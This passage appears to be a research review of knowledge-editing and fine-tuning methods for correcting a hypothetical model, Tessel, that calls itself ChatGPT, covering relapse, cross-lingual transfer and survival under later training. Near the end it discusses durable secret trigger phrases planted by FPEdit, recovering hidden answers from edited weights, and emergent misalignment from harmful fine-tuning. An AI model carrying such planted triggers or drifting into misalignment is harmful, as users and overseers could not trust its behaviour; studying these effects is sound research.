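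These results come from one model and one conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. They concern what kind of thing the model is rather than which model it is, since "language model" would be equally true of Qwen and ChatGPT. The edit also restored the model's usual character after a conversation had changed it, which is probably easier than replacing a name that the model gives by default.

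Even so, the result suggests one way a weight edit could fail. If Tessel has called itself ChatGPT early in a conversation, its stored states may make it more likely to use that name again. Loading corrected weights partway through might not help, because the new model would build its stored states from the old transcript, including the wrong answer. Harbor Lab should test an edit both in a fresh conversation and in one where an earlier reply says "I'm ChatGPT".

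Both experiments changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, but not its weights. The old behavior would return in the next conversation, because the model would compute its activations from the same weights. Neither experiment therefore made the lasting correction that matters to Harbor Lab. ROME changes the weights, so its effect lasts until someone changes them again.

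A developer can sometimes make a temporary change permanent. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a light form of fine-tuning can train a model to add the same fixed list of numbers to its states every time it runs, which is equivalent to pushing them in one direction. Their own edit applied only to the model's past messages, but a fixed addition would also affect the user's messages. In a companion experiment, they found that the model seems to use the same direction to represent the user while it reads the user's messages. A permanent push toward "assistant" might therefore also distort how the model represents the user.

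## Tests of edited facts across paraphrase, languages and indirect questions

A weight edit can last and still change only some of the answers it should. Researchers have built benchmarks that use different kinds of question to find the answers an edit missed. They test edits to facts about people, places and works, such as a footballer's team or an actor's native language. None of them includes questions about the model itself, so their lessons for Tessel are inferences.

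### Questions that depend on the edited fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model also changes the answers that depend on the edited fact and leaves the rest alone. For example, when Lionel Messi joins a new team, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. The benchmark contains several thousand edits, each with about 19 to 27 test questions on average, and the questions fall under six criteria. The table gives the benchmark's own example, in which the musician Prince gains a sibling, and a counterpart in which a model's name changes from ChatGPT to Tessel.

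| Criterion | Question about Prince's family | Question for Tessel | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | "Who is Tessel?" | The assistant giving the answer |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | "Which company made you?" | Harbor Lab |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | "Which assistant wrote the summary above?" | Tessel |
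| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | "What is this chatbot called?" | Tessel |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | "What else do people call you?", at the bank's help desk | Penny |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | "Are you an AI?" | Yes |

Both kinds of compositionality require the model to combine the edited fact with another one. To name its maker, the model has to connect "I" to Tessel and Tessel to Harbor Lab. To say who wrote the summary, it has to recognize the writer as itself and then give its name. Preservation applies only when a question can have several right answers. A model usually has one official name, so the closest case is a name an operator has assigned.

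Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions for which the model already knew the other facts needed. Even so, three weight-changing methods (ROME, MEMIT and MEND) averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. On aliases, they scored at least 87% in every set-up. That is mildly encouraging for questions that say "this chatbot" instead of "you", although those phrases have no word in common, unlike aliases such as "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson".

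In GPT-2, ROME scored 38% on each kind of compositionality and 27% on logical generalization. It also scored only 38% on relation specificity, which covers questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit and that the edit should not have affected. This result is more worrying for Harbor Lab, because a change to a model's name might similarly disturb its answers about whether it is an AI or what it can do.

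The best results came from a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". It scored more than 10 points higher than ROME in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA, and GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with it. A system prompt also supplies facts without changing the weights, so Harbor Lab's prompt would probably change Tessel's indirect answers more reliably than a weight edit would.

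In a sample of LLaMA's failures after ROME edits, the model gave the old answer only about a fifth of the time. In the rest, it avoided the question or made a different error. A tester who searched Tessel's indirect answers for "OpenAI" could therefore miss most of the failures.

Some questions take several steps to answer. "Which country's law governs your maker's privacy policy?" requires the model's name, its maker, the maker's policy and the law that applies to it. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, asks edited models questions with two, three or four steps. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. Compounding errors would explain some of that decline, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, gets all the steps of a four-step question right only 41% of the time. *RIPPLECOT* also describes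 two-step questions as the hardest in RippleEdits, which is true of MEND in the GPT-2 results, but ROME and MEMIT did worse on logical generalization.

### What newer methods score

RippleEdits tested models no newer than GPT-3 and the first LLaMA. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ran a comparable test on Llama 2, using related questions to measure what it calls portability. After edits in English, ROME scored 59 and MEMIT 58. Methods that supply the new fact in the prompt scored 71 without extra training and up to 77 with it.

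These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. A crude kind of fine-tuning scored 53 even though it mostly failed to insert the facts, so most of ROME's 59 points probably did not come from the edit. On this evidence, weight editing in 2025 still changed little beyond the edited fact.

When the new fact is put in the prompt, the model may apply the new answer too widely. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose which examples to place in the prompt. Some examples state the new fact, some reword the question, and some state neighboring facts that should not change. An earlier program, rewarded only when the edit worked, had learned to discard the neighboring facts.

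The new program also earned credit for paraphrases and for keeping neighboring facts intact. With it, Llama 3.2 3B gave the new answer 91% of the time, gave it to a paraphrased question 78% of the time, and answered questions about neighboring facts correctly 63% of the time, up from 41% with the earlier program. Because more than a third of the neighboring answers were still wrong, Harbor Lab's system prompt might need a line such as "ChatGPT is a different assistant, made by OpenAI" as well as one that gives Tessel's name.

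### The same question under ordinary conditions

Papers on editing methods often report that about 96% of edits succeed on the direct question. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that these figures are so high because the usual tests help the model. They took questions that a model got wrong from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used six methods to edit in the right answers, one fact at a time. When they tested Llama 2 much as a user would, the average success rate was 38.5%.

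Their test conditions differed from the usual ones in four ways. They put an instruction before the question, whereas earlier tests repeated the exact wording used for the edit. They also let the edited model build on its own words. Earlier tests gave it the correct preceding words at each step. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model received "Horacio" regardless of what it would have written and only had to add "Coppola". They had another language model judge the whole answer instead of counting matching words. Finally, they let the edited model end its own answer, which earlier tests had cut off at the length of the correct one.

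Separate experiments on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B measured the effect of each change. Put in order, with each row adding one change to those above it, the success rates are:

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model builds on its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
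| Another model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The largest drop came from letting the model finish its answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, an edited model correctly began with "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right answer over and over. For Tessel, the equivalent of the April Fools' Day error would be "I'm Tessel, a large language model trained by OpenAI", which the usual test would accept because it checks only the name.

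The new questions were somewhat harder than the old ones, but that explains little of the fall in success. Realistic conditions reduced average success from about 96% to 56% on CounterFact and 44% on ZsRE, the two standard benchmarks. On the new dataset, success with paraphrased questions fell from 78% to 35%. Two methods that store edits in added components failed almost completely, which lowered the averages. ROME and fine-tuning reached about 60% on the direct question in Llama 2, which is still far too low for correcting a model's own name.

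### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can answer a direct question correctly but return to the old answer when earlier text mentions that answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, a model edited to name a new US president did so when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

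The researchers tried three kinds of opening text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question that contained it. With the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer in 73% of cases after AlphaEdit and in 55% after ROME, although both methods had succeeded on every direct question. With the opening question, the rates for all seven methods were between 29% and 40%. These results show that an edited model can answer every direct question correctly and still return to the old answer in other contexts. Harbor Lab can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which it had already appeared.

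Xie and colleagues traced the cause by copying internal states from a run with the opening text into a run without it. The opening text weakened the new fact in the early layers, at the last word of the subject. The old answer entered in later layers instead, where certain attention heads carried it to the point where the model predicts its reply. ROME and similar methods change feed-forward layers, so an old answer may survive the edit if these attention heads can supply it.

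This situation would come up often for Tessel, because users ask "Are you ChatGPT?", paste in articles about ChatGPT and compare it with Tessel. Some of the effect may be repetition, since any model is more likely to use a name that has been mentioned, but the user would get the wrong name either way.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that editing often ties a subject to an answer regardless of the words between them. They edited models to give the actor Danielle Darrieux's native language as English instead of French. When asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still tended to write "English".

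The paper tested nine recent methods, all of which locate and edit particular weights, on four datasets. With MEMIT in Llama 3 8B, the model completed 98% of the ordinary CounterFact sentences and 69% of the negated ones with the new answer. On ZsRE the figures were 96% and 87%. The paper describes this as a total collapse on every dataset, but its own results contradict that, since the same model gave the new answer to only 6% of the negated sentences on Wiki-Counterfact.

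In the reverse experiment, the researchers edited in the statement that Darrieux's language was *not* English, and models often answered "English" to the ordinary question. With MEMIT, this happened on 82% of the CounterFact facts. An edit based on "I am not ChatGPT" might therefore make the model more likely to give the name Harbor Lab wants to remove. The same words in a system prompt had no such effect on GPT-4o in the self-preference experiments, so the risk probably comes from how the edit works rather than from the wording.

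The final test turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. The right answer was always "true", so random guessing would score about 50%. MEMIT's success in Qwen2.5 7B fell from 93% to 37% on CounterFact and from 97% to 49% on ZsRE. Nearly every method showed a large drop, although EMMET rose from 38% to 74% on the MQuAKE facts.

The evidence suggests shortcuts, but two other causes may have contributed to the results. Language models can have trouble with negation even without editing, and the main results compare edited models only with one another. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, which may have damaged its understanding of ordinary sentences. Harbor Lab would make far fewer edits, and it could ask the model "True or false: you are Tessel" before and after making them.

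### Plain fine-tuning, tested properly

Comparisons of editing methods usually include fine-tuning as a weak baseline. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier studies ran it badly. Those studies trained the model on each fact until it had memorized that fact, and never returned to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set of facts several times.

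The researchers split 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 8B on them. When they trained on one group after another, the model finished with 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first, because later training had overwritten earlier facts. When they mixed the groups and repeated them, it got at least 97% of every group right.

With the same basic method, success rose from 75% to nearly 100% on direct questions and from 67% to 92% on paraphrased ones. For Qwen2.5 7B on CounterFact, the paraphrase score rose only from 26% to 35%. Results for two other kinds of fine-tuning barely improved. One taught the model only the last word of each answer, and the other could change too few weights.

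Updating the weights from several facts at a time did less damage to the models' general abilities, though the edits carried over somewhat less well to paraphrases. Limiting the training to one part of the model, usually a feed-forward matrix in a later layer, also reduced the damage. With these changes, the researchers inserted 100,000 facts without harming the model's general abilities, and edited a model with 72 billion parameters. Their success rate exceeded that of the best competing methods by 34% on average.

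This answers the criticism that fine-tuning can't handle many edits, but not everything in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. In that paper, fine-tuning's score fell from 100% to 53% in tests of one fact at a time. Training order can't explain that fall, because there was no later fact to overwrite the first. Harbor Lab has few facts to teach, so it would gain more from varied wordings than from the better training order. Each fact in these experiments came with only one question and answer, and the researchers suggest adding more to improve paraphrase scores.

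### Edits made in English and tested in other languages

In the most recent study of editing across languages, edits made in English carried over much better to German than to Hindi, Chinese or Urdu. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited CounterFact facts into Llama 3.1 8B. With AlphaEdit, the edits succeeded for 97% of the facts when tested in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu.

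Even these figures overstate how well the edits worked, because an edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, whether or not the model would have written it. In a language where the model never knew the old answer, the new one could also come out as more probable by chance. ROME scored 51% in English but 73% in German, so success did not always decline with distance from English.

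A test based on word matching suggests that almost nothing edited in English or Chinese carries over to the other language. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 facts about Chinese history, literature and other subjects, first in Chinese and then in English. They used MEMIT to insert 1,000 of them into Llama 3 8B in one language or both, then measured how much of each answer's wording matched the expected answer.

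| Language of the edits | Match in Chinese | Match in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| English | 44% | 75% |
| Both | 63% | 73% |

MEMIT's edits probably had almost no effect across languages, in either direction. Its 44% in Chinese after English edits is close to the 43% scored by another method, PMET, whose English edits had evidently failed even in English, where it scored 20%. PMET's scores are probably close to those of an unedited model. Hu and colleagues also show that a model can hold one new answer in English and a different one in Chinese. The surveys of deployed models found the same pattern in names, such as a Claude model that misnamed itself only in Chinese.

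Harbor Lab could correct the fact by editing it separately in each language. In the row for both languages, this worked about as well in each language as editing in that language alone. It requires one edit per language, and any language that Harbor Lab leaves out stays uncorrected.

Wu and colleagues tested more languages. They edited Llama 2 in English and asked questions in 11 other languages. ROME's F1 score was 96 in English, 61 in German, 50 in Chinese, 46 in Turkish, 42 in Russian and 35 in Thai. The crude fine-tuning that had mostly failed in English scored 52 in Chinese, 40 in Russian and 36 in Thai, so ROME's edits apparently had no effect in Chinese or Thai and very little in Russian. Most of the other methods also did worst in Thai.

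Other studies found the same general pattern. *MLaKE* (2025) found that edits transfer better within a language family than between families. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024) reports unstable transfer for Hindi, Tamil and Kannada, which it attributes to scarce training data. It also reports that ROME and MEMIT work less well in languages that build long words from many parts.

Supplying the fact in the prompt worked better here as well. Without further training, scores ranged from 54 in Thai to 83 in Czech. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on pairs in which the new fact was in one language and the question in another, and scores rose to between 86 and 93 in all 11 languages. The training data were only in English and Chinese, so the model had learned a fairly general skill. An English system prompt might enable Tessel to give its name when asked in Thai, especially after this training.

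### Why an edit stays in one language

Verma and colleagues use the editing formula to explain the failure. They first calculate how much of an English edit reaches the same subject in another language, called spillover in the account of ROME above. At the layer they edited, spillover averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. Most of the change doesn't reach a question in Urdu because the model represents the subject so differently in that language.

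The part that does arrive may also point the wrong way. Let *r*₁ be the change that an English edit makes to the layer's output, *r*₂ the change that an edit in the other language would make, and *s* the spillover. The English edit then misses by *r*₂ − *s r*₁. Suppose *r*₂ consists of *g* times *r*₁ plus a remainder *u* at right angles to it. The size of the miss is given by

|*r*₂ − *s r*₁|² / |*r*₁|² = (*g* − *s*)² + |*u*|² / |*r*₁|²

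For German, *g* averaged 0.47 and the relative length of *u* was 0.91, which makes the first term about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. More spillover can shrink only the first term, so it could remove less than a tenth of the squared error.

The researchers tested this by training the model to represent the same subject similarly in different languages. Spillover rose to 0.86 for German and 0.52 for Urdu, while *u* stayed large. ROME's success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 73% to 61% in German. The training also lowered scores on a separate language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points.

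The geometry describes a real obstacle, but it doesn't predict very well which edits will fail. The fall in German could be an overshoot, since spillover of 0.86 far exceeds the 0.49 that a German edit would have needed in that direction. But the averages for Urdu imply a larger miss after the training, yet its success rate went up. Across individual facts, the size of the miss correlated only weakly with success, at 0.22 or less.

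Vocabulary may be a deeper cause. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages and added 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language. For English and Arabic, training on a fact in one language helped a model learn it in the other only 0.9% as much as training on it directly in that other language. For a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

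They then replaced the second language with a copy of English that had the same grammar and meaning but used separate tokens. No knowledge passed between the copies. When they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the figure rose to 83%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent this transfer, at least while a model is first learning.

Fine-tuning a finished model can carry facts across languages better than a weight edit. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed a set of subjects from a model's Persian training text and found that some facts learned in English were still available in Persian, with a transfer score of 39.9%. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the effect of SDF in English carried over to four other languages without loss, though their model was far larger and was trained on many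 varied documents about each claim. No study has compared the methods on the same facts, but SDF looks much more promising than a weight edit for a correction that has to work in many languages.

### "I am Tessel" and "Tessel is me"

An edit that teaches a model "A is B" may leave "B is A" unchanged. This happens with ROME because a question about B starts from B's key, and the spillover from A to B is normally close to zero. Fine-tuning has a similar limitation because it trains the model to produce B after A, which doesn't by itself make A more likely after B. The invented mayor in Berglund and colleagues' experiments is an example.

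The logical generalization criterion in RippleEdits includes some reversals. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Prince must also be that person's sibling. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on this criterion was 54% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. The criterion also covers other logical rules, so neither figure measures reversal alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more of the model's knowledge depends on them.

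"I am Tessel" and "Tessel is me" express the same fact, but a model may learn only one of them. A model that learns only the first can give its name as Tessel and still reply to "Can Tessel read PDFs?" that it isn't familiar with Tessel. A model trained only on text about Tessel can describe what Tessel does with PDFs and still call itself ChatGPT.

A second weight edit for the reverse direction would have to make "me" a likely word after "Tessel is", and the model might then write "Tessel is me" in a news article or attribute the name to a user. Training on conversations is a better way to teach this, because the model can learn to say "Yes, that's me" only in its own turn. Stating the fact in the prompt also helps, since the prompt then contains both names. On facts about popular subjects, LLaMA's accuracy on logical generalization was 57% with a statement in the prompt and 22% with ROME.

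### Which failures to expect with self-beliefs

The failure most likely to affect Tessel is returning to its old answer. In the benchmarks, a passage or question had to mention the old answer to bring it back. Ordinary users would mention "ChatGPT" to Tessel, and the July training experiments suggest that a ChatGPT-like style can bring back the old answer even when nobody mentions the name.

Failures on indirect questions are also likely. GLM 5.2 provides a little direct evidence, since it named itself correctly but sometimes credited OpenAI when asked indirectly. Harbor Lab's task is narrower than the benchmarks, however. RippleEdits covers thousands of subjects, each with its own chain of related facts, and no developer could teach every consequence separately. Harbor Lab only has to correct Tessel's beliefs about itself, and only a few dozen consequences matter much in practice. Harbor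 Lab can train the model directly on questions about its maker, privacy policy and support page, and hold back other questions to test whether the training carries over.

The language results should apply in part to edits of a model's identity. Questions in Thai or Urdu use different words for "you" and "name", so an edit based on English questions could easily fail on them. The name of Darrieux's native language is a different word in each language, which may be one reason the edits had to point in different directions. But "Tessel" can keep the same spelling everywhere, and the experiments with separate vocabularies suggest that shared tokens help.

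Editing a self-belief could damage related facts more than editing a fact about Prince, because so many other facts depend on "I". Losing earlier edits is less of a concern. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, average success fell to about 9% after 1,000 edits made one at a time, but Harbor Lab would need only a small fraction as many and could make them together.

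## Whether a correction survives later training

A correction may work when Harbor Lab makes it and fail a few months later, because companies keep training their models. Harbor Lab might train Tessel further on coding. If it publishes the weights, the bank can fine-tune its own copy on customer-service conversations. Neither kind of training involves Tessel's name, so people may not think to check afterwards whether the correction still holds.

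Most of the evidence on whether corrections survive later training concerns edited facts about the world, so applying it to a model's name is an inference. Fewer experiments have measured what models say about themselves.

### Edited facts after ordinary fine-tuning

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts into GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B and confirmed that every edit had worked. They then took other training material, removed any text that shared keywords with the edited facts so the training couldn't contradict an edit directly, and fine-tuned the edited models on the rest.

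After further training on general instructions and answers, Llama 3 still gave 37% of the new answers inserted with ROME, 63% of those inserted by fine-tuning a single layer, and 82% of those inserted with MALMEN, which uses a second network to compute the weight change. It kept 82–83% of the facts it had learned before the edits, whichever editing method was used. Most of the loss of these facts came from the editing, before the later training began.

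Survival also depended on the kind of later training. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived poorly after training on web pages, film reviews or instructions, but better than other methods' edits after training on short factual sentences like those used to make the edits. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to a format. If so, an edit based on the sentence "I am Tessel" would be less likely to survive in an assistant, because most of an assistant's later training uses conversations.

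A model's confidence was a poor predictor of how long an edit would last. Just after editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers a probability above 99% and facts it had learned before the edit about 60%, but those earlier facts lasted better.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran a much larger comparison, with 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method. The later training mostly used multiple-choice questions that test common sense. These are the success rates for 100 edits based on ZsRE questions:

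| Model and editing method | Before training | After light fine-tuning | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97% | 68% | 18% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93% | 58% | 22% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training all the weights does more damage than light fine-tuning. This is true on average (a 38% loss against 29%), but the average comes largely from Llama 2, and in GPT-J training all the weights did the least damage. The abstract's headline figure, that 25% of successful edits failed, also comes from GPT-J, the most stable of the three models. Some entries in the published results are exact duplicates of others, so small differences deserve little weight.

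AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit protects other knowledge by placing its edits in little-used directions, which later training can overwrite without worsening its own results.

Cheng and colleagues read individual cases and noticed that the surviving answers tended to be common words, such as "English" and "piano", while the lost ones tended to be rarer, such as "Lecanorales", an order of lichens. They don't report a statistical test of this. If the pattern holds generally, "Tessel" would be harder to keep than "ChatGPT".

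The secret phrases that FPEdit plants in a model are unusually durable. Nearly all of them still worked after Wang and colleagues trained the models for three passes through datasets of 15,000 to 52,000 examples. The phrases may last because they are short, fixed strings that rarely appear in ordinary training text, an advantage that Tessel's name wouldn't have.

There is less evidence on whether facts taught through synthetic documents survive. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, who gave models extra training before post-training to improve their alignment and found that the effects often did not survive post-training. The study concerned behavior rather than taught facts, so it only gives Harbor Lab a reason to test Tessel again after each stage.

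### Protecting the edited layers

If later training erases an edit by changing the layers that hold it, Harbor Lab could freeze those layers. Wen and Zhang had some success with this. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived as well as known ones. Training five neighboring layers at a time did the most damage when the five were centered on the edited layer.

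Cheng and colleagues got a different result with 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2. The edits succeeded 96% of the time before training and 98% after training all layers. The success rate fell to 66% after training only the edited layers, but also fell to 72% after training only the other layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each layer changes more when fewer layers are trained.

ROME's formula suggests another reason. The edit responds to a key produced by earlier layers. If training changes those layers, the edit can remain in the weights but no longer match the key. Wen and Zhang's best result fits this explanation, because they kept every layer up to and including the edited one frozen. Harbor Lab could do the same, which would somewhat limit what Tessel can learn, but it couldn't make the bank do so.

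The layer results are less reliable than they look, because they evidently depend heavily on details of the training. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, the result for the same model, editing method and number of edits fell to between 48% and 66% after training on all layers.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal states. Fine-tuning moved them much further than editing had, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. The edits were probably lost because they were small compared with the changes fine-tuning made for other reasons, not because fine-tuning specifically reversed them.

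### Is the old answer still in the weights?

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to undo edits using only the edited model, without knowing which fact had changed or having the original weights.

Any weight matrix *W′* can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

*W′* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers, and σ gives the size of the piece. A ROME edit adds one piece of this form to the original matrix. The edit has to be strong enough to override the old answer, so Youssef and colleagues expected it to be among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the edit.

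They deleted the largest few pieces and checked whether the model's next word matched its next word before the edit. With the best number of deletions, the two matched for about 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In Llama 3, deleting pieces did not lower scores on six tests of general ability. AlphaEdit's changes were more spread out. Reversing them in Llama 3 took more than 2,000 deletions and worked 64% of the time.

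Researchers could also recover an edit's new answer from the weights. They trained part of the model to output the inserted answer when given the edited matrices. This worked for 91–99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, but for under 3% of AlphaEdit edits.

These edits therefore hid the old answer without removing it. If Harbor Lab corrected Tessel's name with ROME and published the weights, someone could probably recover the old answer, "ChatGPT", without knowing what the edit was.

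Ordinary training seems to have a different effect. Wen and Zhang used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that Apple, not Microsoft, developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99%. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, its top answers were Intel (25%), Nokia (15%) and Google (8%). Microsoft was not among them, and in general the original answer rarely came back. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases old knowledge well.

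The two results are compatible. A ROME edit subtracts the old output and adds the new one, as the gap (−1, 1) did in the worked example with Tessel. Deleting the whole edit restores both numbers, but random damage could weaken support for Harbor Lab without restoring support for OpenAI. A Tessel that lost its correction this way might call itself Claude or Gemini instead of ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning may also leave old knowledge in place. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial language with known rules, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of those rules. The models quickly stopped producing text with the missing rules, but they could still interpret such text in context until they had been trained for much longer. An artificial grammar is very different from a name, but the July experiments suggested something similar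 when a Qwen model that had learned to say "Qwen" began using Claude's name after one pass of training on Claude's answers.

### Adding more edits

Harbor Lab might also need to edit Tessel again, for instance when its version number changes. Older methods perform badly over long sequences of edits, but the best recent ones do much better. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to Mistral 7B, 100 at a time, using facts from the ZsRE dataset. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both ended at 0%, while the newer UltraEdit reached 85% and the researchers' own method, StableEdit, reached 87%. The unedited model already scored 44%, so the two newer methods gained roughly 40 points. After 500,000 edits on another dataset, StableEdit still scored between 71% and 75% in three models.

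Both successful methods rescale the signals from which they compute each edit, replacing each new signal *z* with (*z* − *m*)/σ, where *m* and σ are the average and spread of all signals so far. This removes the component the edits share and keeps any one change from growing too large, so later edits interfere less with earlier ones. The estimates of *m* and σ improve over time, which is why early edits can help later ones. When Ma and colleagues removed the rescaling from StableEdit, its score on one dataset fell from 79% to 39%, the same as with no editing.

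As long as Harbor Lab has the original weights, it can more simply keep a list of corrections and apply the whole list afresh each time. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), edits to 10,000 facts still work when made together, while leading methods that make them one after another perform much worse.

Tessel's name, maker and version are all facts about one subject, which may make them harder to edit than unrelated facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested edits that share a subject, and its own method scored 67% overall after 20 successive edits to Llama 3.1 8B and 59% after 40. Correcting a few facts about Tessel would take fewer edits than that, but even 67% is poor for something as basic as a name. These studies also tested whether edits survive further edits, so a method that does well in them could still lose its edits when the bank fine-tunes the model.

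### Harmful training and the question "Who are you?"

Training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that such training can also disrupt what a model says about itself.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on material such as risky financial advice, bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art. They then asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times and took two measures:

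- Accuracy is the share of answers that contain an expected word, such as "Qwen" or "Alibaba" for the Qwen model.
- Diversity is the number of groups the answers fall into when software puts answers with similar meanings together.

The original models' answers about their identity fell into one or two groups. Most of the fine-tuned models named themselves correctly much less often and gave many different answers, sometimes dozens. Tagade and colleagues call this fragmentation. It resembles Perceptron Mk1's long list of names more than Kimi K2's consistent claim to be Claude.

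Both measures are crude because a search for "GPT" would count "I am not ChatGPT" as correct, and an answer like "I'm an assistant" would lower accuracy without being false. The result also doesn't show that only harmful training has this effect. In the August follow-up to the July experiments, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 identified less with their own names after a little training on harmless human answers.

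After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code, it still answered "Who are you?" normally. But when Tagade and colleagues added the instruction "Respond in Python string", which asks for the answer as code, the disruption appeared. The insecure examples were also code, so the format probably brought back what the model had learned from them. If Harbor Lab trained Tessel on coding and then asked its name only in ordinary chat, the lab might miss the same kind of damage.

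### Training a model to recognize its own writing

Most of the harmful training also made the models worse at picking out their own writing, leaving them at about the level of guessing. Tagade and colleagues tried to restore this ability by training a model on 2,000 pairs of news summaries. In each pair, the model had written one summary and Claude the other, and the model was trained to choose its own.

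Self-recognition training, applied after harmful training, cut GPT-4.1's average misbehavior score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions worked about as well. In Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four.

Self-recognition training worked better as prevention. When given to GPT-4.1 before the harmful examples, it was the only kind of training that reduced all four measures of misbehavior. Across the three models, it was also the only kind that never substantially increased misbehavior. Training with randomly assigned labels increased misbehavior in Qwen and Seed. OpenAI's safety checks blocked the GPT-4.1 versions that had received both random-label and harmful training, so nobody could measure them.

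All of these scores concern misbehavior. They don't show whether a model that had lost its name began to give it again.

A related method may be more useful to Harbor Lab. Tagade and colleagues mixed GPT-4.1's original descriptions of itself into the harmful training data, with at most one for every two harmful examples. This reduced misbehavior more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples did. Harbor Lab could add some questions about Tessel's identity to each later round of training. That would probably help preserve the name, though nobody seems to have measured this effect.

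### Qwen's default prompt

Qwen2.5's chat template adds the line "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" whenever a conversation has no system prompt. The harmful datasets had no system prompts, so the template added this line to every training example. When Tagade and colleagues removed it, misbehavior fell on all three datasets they tested, by more than half for risky financial advice.

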